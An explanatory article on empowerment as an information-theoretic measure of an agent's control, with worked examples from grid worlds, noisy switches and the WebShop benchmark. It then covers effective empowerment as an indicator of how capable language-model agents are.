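# Empowerment as a measure of what AI agents can do, and how it differs from task reward

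## Agents, rewards and bits: what the measure is built from

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens to it later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. This definition does not mention a task. Empowerment began in 2005 as an idea about what animals and robots might do when they have no particular goal. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it as an indicator of how capable an AI agent is. Their agents are programs in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its surroundings and writes down what to do next.

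The description of agents and rewards comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to act from feedback, and the bits come from the theory of communication.

### An agent in a shop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million products from Amazon, where an agent shops for someone. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks a colour and a size, perhaps goes back to compare, and then clicks the button to buy.

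The *state* is the environment's condition at a given moment. In WebShop, it is the current web page, which can be a search page, a list of results, a product page or a page of product details. An *action* is anything the agent can do in that state. The agent can type a query on the search page and click a button on any other page. The *transition probability* T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In WebShop, the same click on the same page always has the same result, so each probability is 0 or 1. In a real shop, an item can sell out between two clicks, so the same click can have different results and the probabilities can be between 0 and 1.

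Adding a reward and a discount factor (both explained below) gives a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent acting step by step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that still matters, such as the colour the agent has already picked, must therefore be part of the state.

The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent sees, which may not be all of it. In WebShop, for example, each product has hidden attributes that the software uses to grade the purchase but never shows to the agent.

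The agent's *policy*, π(a | s), is its rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. On a page of results, for example, an agent might open the first product with probability 0.7 and ask for the next page with probability 0.3. For a language-model agent, Song and colleagues count the prompt, including any memory of earlier steps and any instruction to reason before acting, as part of what determines the policy. The same model with two different prompts therefore has two policies, which may achieve quite different results.

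### From tasks to a score

A *task reward* is a number that measures how well the agent did a given task, by criteria that somebody else set. In WebShop, the agent receives a single reward between 0 and 1 when it makes the purchase. The software counts how many of the requested attributes and options the product has, adds one point if the price is within the limit, and divides by the number of points available. It then multiplies the result by a factor that lowers the reward if the product is the wrong type. (Without that factor, butter could score well on a request for plant-based meat, since both might be "non-GMO" and come in a pack of two.) The sneaker request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, which makes four points available. An agent that buys soft-soled rain sneakers for 80 dollars, but in red, earns 3/4.

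A benchmark turns such rewards into a score by averaging over many tasks. Yao and colleagues report two averages: a *task score*, which is 100 times the average reward, and a *success rate*, the share of tasks on which the agent earned the full reward of 1. The 0.75 earned for the red sneakers raises only the task score. A crude rule that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result had a task score of 45.6 but a success rate of only 9.6%. The best agent trained in 2022 had a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%, compared with 82.1 and 59.6% for human experts. These results no longer reflect what machines can do, but researchers still distinguish the two measures. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) treats success in WebShop as all or nothing and reports it alongside the graded reward.

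Neither score takes any account of how long the agent took. *Discounted reward* does. It multiplies a reward that arrives at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

discounted reward = Σ γᵗ rₜ

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 on completion and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that finishes after 10 steps gets a discounted reward of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and one that finishes after 20 steps gets 0.9²⁰, about 0.12. Both have a success rate of 100%, but the first gets nearly three times the discounted reward.

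The discount can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a quick agent completes 40% of its tasks, always in 10 steps, and a slow one completes 60%, always in 20. The slow agent has the higher success rate, but with γ at 0.9 the quick one earns more discounted reward, 0.14 against 0.07. If γ is raised to 0.99, delay reduces the reward less and the slow agent leads, with 0.49 against 0.36. The choice of γ therefore determines how much speed matters, and a claim that some measure "tracks performance" may hold for success rate or discounted reward but not both. In tests on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, Song and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o succeeded about equally often, but o3 needed more steps and so earned less discounted reward.

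We can also read γ as the chance of surviving each step. If the shop had a 10% chance of closing for good at every step, an agent that needs 10 steps would reach the till with probability 0.9¹⁰, the same 0.35. The discounted reward is the agent's expected reward in that shop.

### Bits, and a noisy switch

The engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selected from a set of possible messages, and its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one *bit*. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, so two relays, which have four joint positions, store two bits, and N relays store N bits.

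That holds if all the possibilities are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, there is less to find out, and the right quantity is the *entropy*:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The same probabilities could describe an agent in the shop that spends half its steps on product pages, a quarter on results pages, and an eighth each on search and detail pages. The entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if the agent visited all four kinds of page equally often. So identifying the kind of page the agent is on takes 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average, if you ask about product pages first and results pages second. A machine that prints the digits of π has zero entropy however long it runs, because its output is fixed in advance.

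*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowledge of one quantity gives, on average, about another. Consider a wall switch X with two positions and a lamp Y that is on or off. Somebody puts the switch up half the time and down half the time, and an observer in the next room can see only the lamp. Before looking, the observer is uncertain about the switch by H(X) = 1 bit. After looking, some uncertainty H(X | Y) may remain. The difference is what the lamp gave away:

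I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If the switch always works, nothing remains uncertain and the mutual information is 1 bit. Now let the switch give the wrong result 10% of the time. When the observer sees light, the switch is up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, and the uncertainty left over is the entropy of that pair of probabilities:

h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

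So the mutual information is 1 − h(0.1), about 0.53 bits.

A switch that works nine times in ten loses almost half its information. Shannon explained this kind of loss using a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles 1% of them. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. He also considered the extreme case, in which the received digits have nothing to do with the transmitted ones. Half of them would still be right by chance, so simply subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though no information gets through and tossing a coin at the receiving end would do just as well.

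A switch that gives the wrong result every time still carries a full bit, because an observer can work out the switch's position by reversing what the lamp shows. Mutual information depends on how reliably the lamp responds to the switch, not on whether anyone got the light they wanted.

An equivalent formula averages over single events:

I(X; Y) = average of log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

The ratio is the probability of the outcome given the switch's position, divided by its overall probability. When the noisy switch works, the term is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about +0.85 bits. When it fails, the term is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. The average of the two, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.53 bits. This average is never negative, even when some of its terms are.

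Mutual information is symmetric between switch and lamp, so it doesn't identify which one, if either, affects the other. Someone calculating it carelessly can therefore mistake a coincidence for influence. Suppose a light sensor turns on a lamp at dusk, and the switch next to it is dead. If an occupant puts the switch up every evening and down every morning, the mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 bit, even though the occupant has no influence on the lamp. The solution is to compute the mutual information separately for evening and for day, and then average the two. Neither the switch nor the lamp varies within either period, so the average is zero. This average is the *conditional mutual information*, I(X; Y | S), where S is the time of day in this example. For an agent, S is the state in which it chooses its action.

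So far the person at the switch used both positions equally often. *Channel capacity* removes the dependence on such habits. A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with certain probabilities, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can give:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

MacKay's standard textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, calls a channel like the noisy switch a binary symmetric channel and uses the same 10% error rate for a bad disk drive. Its capacity is the 0.53 bits already found, because using the two positions equally often transmits the most information. Using one position more often than the other transmits less, as a short calculation for several switches shows.

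| How often the switch gives the wrong result | Both positions used equally (capacity) | Up nine times in ten | Always up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0 |

Each row of the table shows one device, and the columns show different habits of the person using it. Someone who never touches a perfect switch transmits nothing through it, yet its capacity is still 1 bit.

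Shannon defined capacity as he did because it marks the limit of reliable communication. He proved that at any rate below capacity a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes, and that above capacity no code can. Simple codes fall well short of this limit. MacKay shows that sending every digit three times over the 10% channel and taking a majority vote cuts errors to about 3%, at a third of the original speed. The theorem concerns long messages, but people mostly use switches one flip at a time. The noisy switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits, and a person who puts it up once to turn the light on gets light with probability 0.9.

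### Comparing bits with rewards

A *rank correlation* (usually Spearman's, written Rₛ) replaces each value on two scales with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree, from +1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It ignores the size of the gaps between values, so two measures can have a perfect rank correlation even if one triples where the other hardly changes.

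A comparison like this is necessary because bits and rewards have no common unit. Defining a reward requires someone to decide what the agent is for, which takes work for every new task, whereas mutual information and capacity need only the probabilities that link actions to outcomes. The backwards switch shows that those probabilities may leave out what a user cares about. But an agent whose actions have no reliable effect on anything is unlikely to do well at tasks, so the question is whether a number computed without any task can predict how well an agent would do on tasks.

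## Empowerment as the capacity of a channel from actions to future states

An agent's actions and what it senses afterwards form a channel, just as the switch and the lamp do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, proposed the capacity of this channel as a measure of how much control an agent has. They wanted an alternative to utility functions, which assign a number to each situation so that an adaptive machine can choose between situations. Designers had to write and tune a new function by hand for every system and task.

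Animals face a similar problem. One wrong move can kill them, and populations are small, so death alone seems too sparse a signal for evolution to prepare a species for every situation. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that a single, general function might guide an animal from moment to moment. They started from goods that particular creatures pursue, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, each of which gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly come to value "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

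But counting moves is a poor way to measure options, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have several. Channel capacity handles both problems. Let Aⁿ be a sequence of n actions that an agent carries out from state s, and let Sₙ be its sensor reading at the end. The n-step empowerment of s is

E(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s)

Because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, it doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions don't affect what it later senses.

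### Counting outcomes on a grid

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. Once we know the sequence, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. If there are N of them, then

E(s) = log₂ N

An agent on a 5-by-5 grid can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and it senses which cell it is in. A move into the outer wall has no effect. From the centre, the agent can be in any of 5 cells after one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so the agent can be in only 3 cells after one step and its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

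| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from the centre | Empowerment | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

The 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 cells from the centre. For example, north then east ends in the same cell as east then north, so the two count as one option.

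In the companion paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv did the same calculation for a 10-by-10 maze with internal walls. Salge and colleagues reproduce their five-step map, where empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. These values correspond to 11 reachable cells in the most cramped places and about 46 in the most open.

### Noise, and the reason for the maximum

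On a slippery floor, a random pick from the five actions replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. From the centre, the agent then ends up in the intended cell with probability 0.8, because the random pick sometimes matches its choice, and in each of the other four cells with probability 0.05. One-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1.20, although the agent can still reach the same five cells. In the corner, it falls from 1.58 bits to 0.79. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states. In the slippery centre, that number is 2^1.20, or about 2.3, so the agent has as much influence as it would with 2.3 perfectly reliable options.

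The maximisation matters when several actions lead to the same state. In the corner of the dry grid, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is. Giving every action the same probability would be simpler, but the agent would then stay put 60% of the time. The mutual information would be 1.37 bits rather than 1.58, even though the duplicate actions don't reduce the number of states the agent can reach.

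Jung and colleagues give an extreme case in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits). This is close to the zero we would get if all 100 actions did the same thing. At capacity, the 99 equivalent actions share a probability of one half and the hundredth gets the other half. The mutual information is then log 2 = 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which corresponds to the agent's two distinct options.

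The gap can also widen with the number of steps. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions and can fall into a trap that it cannot leave. From one state, the two actions have different outcomes, so the effective number of options over one step is 2. Over five steps, a large share of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, so choosing uniformly among them gives an effective number of only 1.14. Capacity still gives 2, because the distribution that achieves it puts all the probability on sequences with distinct outcomes.

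The argument for taking the maximum over action distributions is that empowerment measures a body without a controller, so there are no habits to average over. A uniform distribution would also make the result depend on how many redundant actions the designer listed. The drawback is that an agent may be unable to use the options that capacity counts. An agent that tries the 100 actions at random will find the useful one about once in a hundred attempts, but its empowerment is still one bit.

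### Finding the maximum

When outcomes are noisy, the best probabilities usually have no simple formula. The standard method for finding them is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. Its input is the probability p(s | a) of each outcome after each action, where an "action" may be a whole sequence of actions.

1. Give every action the same probability.
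2. For each action, compute d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ], where p(s) is the overall probability of outcome s under the current action probabilities. This measures, in bits, how distinctive the action's outcomes are.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
4. Average d(a) over the actions to estimate the capacity. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

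An agent stands in front of a stiff door, which stays shut if the agent waits and opens half the time if it pushes. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, the door opens 25% of the time and stays shut 75%. Waiting then has d = log₂(1/0.75), about 0.415 bits, and pushing has d = ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75), about 0.208 bits. Waiting, the more predictable action, is also more informative, so the algorithm shifts probability towards it.

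| Round | Probability of pushing | d for waiting | d for pushing | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The probabilities stop changing when both actions are equally distinctive, because shifting probability from one to the other would then gain nothing. In the example with 100 actions, this takes one round. The hundredth action has d = log₂ 100, so step 3 multiplies its probability by 100, and rescaling makes it exactly one half. The algorithm can start from other probabilities, but none may be zero, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

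The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon. Five actions make 25 two-step sequences but almost 10 million ten-step ones, and in Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states, the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues' survey describes a way to reduce this work by keeping only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and building longer ones from their endpoints. Listing all sequences is infeasible for agents that read and write text, so Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner train neural networks to estimate the information from samples.

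### What the designer still chooses

The formula for empowerment does not include a task, but computing it requires choosing how far ahead to look, what the agent senses, and whether it can react along the way. These choices can change which states have the highest empowerment.

Changing the horizon n can reverse which of two states has higher empowerment. In one step, an agent in the middle of a sealed 3-by-3 room can reach 5 cells, while an agent in the middle of a long corridor one cell wide can reach 3. The room can never give more than 9 cells, but the corridor gives 2n + 1, which is 11 at five steps. Lengthening the horizon therefore shifts the measure from favouring local freedom of movement to favouring access to distant places.

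A horizon can also be too long to be useful. On the 5-by-5 grid, an agent can reach every cell from every other cell in eight steps, so all 25 cells have an empowerment of 4.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes the centre from a corner. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because to an all-powerful agent every place is equally good. With a short horizon, anything just out of reach has no effect on empowerment. A movable object, for example, raises empowerment only where the agent can reach it within n steps.

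The choice of sensors matters just as much. In the companion paper of 2005, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid and computed five-step empowerment for every cell. If the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box, because two paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places. If the agent could still push the box but not see it, every cell had the same empowerment. If the box was too heavy to push, it blocked the agent's way and lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent could see it.

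Klyubin and colleagues accepted this dependence deliberately. They asked whether turning a page with the left hand is a different action from turning it with the right. The result is the same to someone who looks only at the page, but different to someone who also feels their hands. They therefore defined what an agent does by what the agent itself can perceive, an idea they took from the psychologist James Gibson's theory of perception. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result.

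Sensors also limit empowerment. In one of the 2005 experiments, the agent had a sensor with 16 possible readings, which showed roughly in which direction a signal source lay, so the agent's empowerment could not exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. When the agent could jump far enough in one move, it reached 4 bits at all six places that Klyubin and colleagues tested, using only four different actions. Any greater ability to move would not have changed the number. It is also a mistake to include too much in what the agent senses. If the agent on the 5-by-5 grid also sensed a record of its own past actions, all 25 two-step sequences would have different outcomes, and its empowerment would be 4.64 bits in every cell, including the corners.

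We can also compute empowerment from the whole path instead of the final reading, as the original paper allowed. From the centre of the grid, two steps can produce 25 different paths, so the agent has 4.64 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.70 if we count only final cells. From a corner there are 11 paths, which give 3.46 bits instead of 2.58.

In continuous worlds, empowerment also depends on the choice of resolution. Suppose five actions push a cart by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 millimetres. With a perfect position sensor, the cart has 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as if the pushes were 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres. With a sensor that rounds to the nearest centimetre, it has zero. Jung and colleagues note that empowerment is always at its maximum in a deterministic continuous world where every action leads to a distinct state. They therefore add a small amount of random noise to their simulations.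 The amount of noise in effect sets how large a difference between states must be before it counts.

### Scripts and reactions

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*, meaning the agent picks its whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without adjusting to what it senses. In a *closed-loop* version, later actions can depend on what the agent has sensed so far.

Suppose a wall switch controls a lamp, its wiring is equally likely to be normal or reversed, and a label shows which just before the agent presses the switch. If the agent chooses up or down before seeing the label, the lamp comes on half the time either way, so the agent's open-loop empowerment over the lamp is zero. If the agent reads the label first, it can turn the lamp on or off as it likes, so its empowerment is one bit.

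(If the label were visible from the start, even the open-loop formula would give 1 bit, because we compute it separately for each starting state. The first formula of 2005 did not separate starting states, and for an agent that cannot tell them apart it would give zero. Salge and colleagues report the general result: knowing more about the starting state can raise average empowerment but never lower it.)

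Because ordinary mutual information is symmetric, in a closed loop it would also count the influence of the label on the agent. *Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only one direction:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁,…,Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions up to time t reduce uncertainty about the reading at time t when the earlier readings are already known. For the switch, the first term is for the label and is zero, because the agent cannot affect the wiring. The second is for the lamp when the label is known, and is 1 bit.

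*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines empowerment as the largest directed information from an agent's actions to its whole path, over all policies that may react to the past. This is never less than the open-loop value, because those policies include ones that ignore what the agent senses. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) also starts from directed information, but its general definition, as described in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), lets the researcher choose one time window for the actions and another for the observations.

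Salge and colleagues expected in their survey that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, but Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) found a clear exception in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*. They simulated an agent on a narrow bridge, three steps long, with water on both sides and a large open area at the far end. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and an agent that falls into the water can do nothing more. Open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent that moved only towards higher empowerment would never cross. With feedback, the agent can correct its course after a gust, and closed-loop empowerment rose steadily across the bridge. Without wind, the two versions gave identical values.

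In this experiment, Tiomkin and colleagues' closed-loop measure is the maximum information that all earlier actions *and sensor readings* give about the final reading, which differs from directed information. Suppose that a coin lands at the first step and then stays where it is, and the agent can't affect it. The earlier reading predicts the final one perfectly, so their measure gives 1 bit, whereas directed information gives zero. Tiomkin and colleagues chose their formula because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can maximise it, and they acknowledge that it includes the effects of noise in the environment. The gap they found between closed and open loops in windy worlds may therefore partly reflect predictability rather than control.

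### How universal the measure is

Klyubin and colleagues called empowerment universal because its definition is the same for every agent and environment. The same definition applies to both a bacterium and a program that uses a web browser.

Salge and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent could change its body completely and still have a "comparable" empowerment value. The values would have the same unit, but the examples above show that this is not enough to make them comparable. The same cell of the same grid has 2.32, 3.70 or 4.64 bits of empowerment, depending on the horizon and on whether we count endpoints or paths. They describe what varies between applications as "minor niche-dependent parameters", but in their own survey, changing whether an agent can see a box turns a map with a clear peak into a flat one.

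Designers of an empowerment calculation choose what counts as a different outcome, and this choice can bring back some of the purposes they would otherwise state in a reward function. Jung and colleagues computed empowerment for a simulated taxi whose state included its own position, the passenger's position and the destination. Empowerment was higher than usual around the spot where a passenger was waiting, and around the destination once the passenger was in the car. No reward marked these places as important, but somebody had decided to include the passenger in the state. Without that variable, the waiting passenger would have been irrelevant to the calculation, like the invisible box.

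Two empowerment values in bits can be meaningfully compared only if they were calculated with the same horizon, sensors, resolution and treatment of feedback, or if a difference in these is the subject of the study, as when Klyubin and colleagues compared sensors.

### Having options and using them

The action probabilities that achieve capacity are used only to score a state and do not describe how an empowered agent behaves. Tiomkin and colleagues distinguish the "probing" sequences in the calculation, which the agent never carries out, from the actions it takes. An agent that seeks empowerment computes the score of each neighbouring state and moves to the one with the highest score.

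On the 5-by-5 grid with a horizon of two steps, such an agent would start in a corner with 2.58 bits, pass through cells with 3.00, 3.46 and 3.58 bits, and stay in the centre, which has 3.70, because every neighbouring cell has less. If it chose its actions there with the probabilities that achieve capacity, it would be equally likely to end up in any of 13 cells, most of which have lower empowerment. Instead, like the person who never touches a perfect switch, it always picks the same action, so its behaviour in the centre transmits no information even though the capacity there is 3.70 bits.

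The same distinction limits what we can learn about AI agents from the 2005 measure. Two language models that use the same browser, with the same pages, buttons and horizon, have the same empowerment on every page, even if one shops competently and the other clicks at random. To tell them apart, Song and colleagues drop the maximum and compute the mutual information under each agent's own policy.

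## Effective empowerment: from what a situation allows to what an agent does

A measure that distinguishes a skilled agent from an unskilled one in the same situation has to include the agent's policy. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) introduced such a measure, *effective empowerment*, for a different purpose in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They trained a program to assist a person without knowing the person's goal, by making the person's actions more influential, which might mean moving an obstacle out of the way. Their measure uses the actual policies instead of the best possible ones because they had records of how the person behaved, but not of how someone with a better policy would have behaved. This also suited their aim of helping the person reach the states that person tends to seek rather than every possible state.

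Song and colleagues apply the same quantity to the language-model agent itself.

### The definition

For an agent in state s, the influence of its next action is

I(a; s\* | s) = average of log₂ [ P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s) ]

Effective empowerment is the average of this quantity over the states that the agent visits:

E(π) = average over s of I(a; s\* | s)

Here a is the action the agent draws from its policy π(a | s), and s\* is the state τ steps later if the agent keeps following the same policy. The numerator is the probability of s\* given both s and a. The denominator is the probability of s\* given only s, which we get by averaging the numerator over actions, weighted by π(a | s).

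The number of steps τ is random. After each step, the look-ahead stops with probability 1 − γ, so τ equals k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, which is a *geometric distribution*. With γ at 0.9, the average look-ahead is 10 steps. About half of the sampled states are at most 7 steps away, and about one in eight is more than 20 steps away. Designers no longer choose a fixed horizon n, but they still choose γ. (Song and colleagues start their count at zero steps, which includes the present state. That term adds nothing, because an action cannot change the state in which the agent takes it.)

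Effective empowerment drops the maximum from the 2005 measure and makes two other changes. The input to the channel is a single action instead of the whole sequence used in n-step empowerment, and the agent's later behaviour is part of the channel. For example, if an agent always undoes its last move, its first move has no influence on where it is two steps later. Song and colleagues also define the measure over states instead of sensor readings, so a change counts even if the agent never perceives it.

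Song and colleagues write effective empowerment with a random look-ahead in two ways that can differ, though they treat them as equal. One is the information about a state at an unknown distance, and the other is the average of the information at each distance. Suppose one action turns a lamp on after one step and off after two, another action does the reverse, and an agent chooses between them with equal probability. An observer who knows whether one or two steps have passed learns 1 bit about the action from the lamp. An observer who doesn't know, and considers both equally likely, learns nothing, because the lamp is on half the time after either action. Song and colleagues' estimation method uses only the present observation, the action and a later observation, without the number of steps between them, so it corresponds to the second observer, whose information is never higher than the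 first's.

### Scores for one state and one action

If we fix the state and average only over actions and later states, we get the effective empowerment of that state. If we fix the action as well, we get a score for a single choice.

On a page of search results, an agent opens the first product with probability 0.7 and asks for the next page with probability 0.3. We look one step ahead and assume each click has one certain result. Opening the product then scores log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, and asking for the next page scores log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. The page's score is the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.88 bits. The capacity of the same two clicks is 1 bit.

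A single action's score is the quantity d(a) from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, calculated with the agent's own action probabilities instead of the best ones. An action with a distinctive outcome therefore scores higher the more rarely the agent takes it. Myers and colleagues state that the mutual information equals the largest of these scores. This is true at capacity, where all the actions in use have the same score, but not for every policy. In this example, the largest score is 1.74 bits and the mutual information is 0.88 bits.

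To score a whole path, Myers and colleagues multiply the value of the state at each step t by γᵗ and add up the results, so that their assistant also plans for the influence the person will have later. Song and colleagues use an average, which is in bits per step and doesn't grow just because a path is longer. But the average depends on where the agent spends its time, so an agent can raise its score by lingering on pages with many useful links, without choosing any better on each page.

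### An agent that never varies

An agent whose only task is to buy one particular pair of sneakers, and which always does so with the same clicks, has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, although its success rate is 100%. On every page it visits, one action has probability 1, so knowing the action adds nothing to knowing the page. The numerator and the denominator are therefore equal, and the logarithm is zero. This holds even if the shop responds unpredictably, because the agent's choice on a given page still doesn't vary.

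Similarly, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent following a deterministic policy towards a known goal generates no directed information. They conclude that pursuing a goal and maximising directed information are opposite activities, because a rational agent pursuing a goal tends towards a deterministic policy, while maximising directed information requires randomness.

Language models usually sample their output from a range of likely continuations, so a score of exactly zero would be unusual, but a model that is confident about a single task will score close to zero. An agent's actions in a given state can vary because its goals change between occasions or because it acts partly at random, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

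### Two steps on a line

We invented the following example to compare the two sources. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and takes two steps, each of +1 or −1, so it finishes at +2, 0 or −2. We measure how much each step influences the final position.

One agent has the goal +2 or the goal −2, with equal probability, and never makes a mistake. An observer can infer from its first step where it will finish, so that step provides 1 bit of information. The second step provides 0 bits, because the agent always continues from +1 to +2 or from −1 to −2. The average over the two steps is 0.5 bits.

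A second agent ignores its goal and chooses each step by tossing a coin. After a first step of +1 it can finish at +2 or 0, and after −1 it can finish at 0 or −2. The first step therefore gives 0.5 bits of information about the final position. The second step determines which of two positions the agent finishes at, so it gives 1 bit. The average is 0.75 bits, so the random agent scores higher than the one that always reaches its goal.

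The table adds agents that take the wrong step 10% of the time, and agents with one or three possible goals. When an agent has several possible goals, each is equally likely. An agent with goal 0 first steps in either direction with equal probability, then tries to step back.

| Possible goals | Wrong steps | First step | Second step | Average | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | None | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
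| +2 | 10% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 81% |
| +2, −2 | None | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| +2, −2 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 81% |
| +2, 0, −2 | None | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 100% |
| +2, 0, −2 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 84% |
| Any (agent steps at random) | – | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 25–33% |

The three agents that never make a mistake are equally skilled, but they score 0, 0.50 and 0.79 bits with one, two and three possible goals, respectively. With one or two possible goals, mistakes raise the score. With three, the agents rank in order of skill, with the faultless agent first, the careless one second and the random one last. However, the random agent scores only 0.04 bits less than the faultless one, even though it reaches its goal just a third of the time.

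With three goals, the ranking is correct because the goals cover every possible finishing position evenly. The two steps' scores add up to the entropy of the final position, which cannot exceed 1.58 bits, the entropy of three equally likely positions. An agent that succeeds at these goals reaches this maximum, so mistakes can only lower its score.

These numbers depend on measuring influence at the end of the walk. If we use a geometric look-ahead instead and let the agent rest at its final position, the faultless agent with two goals still scores 0.5 bits and the random agent scores between 0.75 and 1. A random walker's step gives 1 bit about its position one step later, 0.5 bits two steps later and only 0.08 bits ten steps later. If an agent always walks towards one of two distant goals, its first step gives 1 bit about its position any number of steps later. A long look-ahead therefore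 gives higher scores to agents that stick to a plan, but only while an observer cannot yet tell which plan it is. Over ten steps, a faultless agent walking to +10 or −10 averages 0.1 bits per step about its final position, and the random walker averages 0.27.

### What the first step gives away

The first step of the agent with two goals contributes 1 bit, while the random walker's first step contributes only 0.5, although both steps cover the same distance. They differ because the goal determines both of the agent's steps, so the first step reveals the second.

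An experimenter could separate these effects by choosing the first step with a coin toss. An agent that wants to reach +2 but is forced to −1 would then step right and finish at 0. The final position is now the sum of a random step and an independent step towards the goal, as in a random walk, so the first step gives 0.5 bits of information about the final position. Only half of the original bit therefore measures the effect of the step itself.

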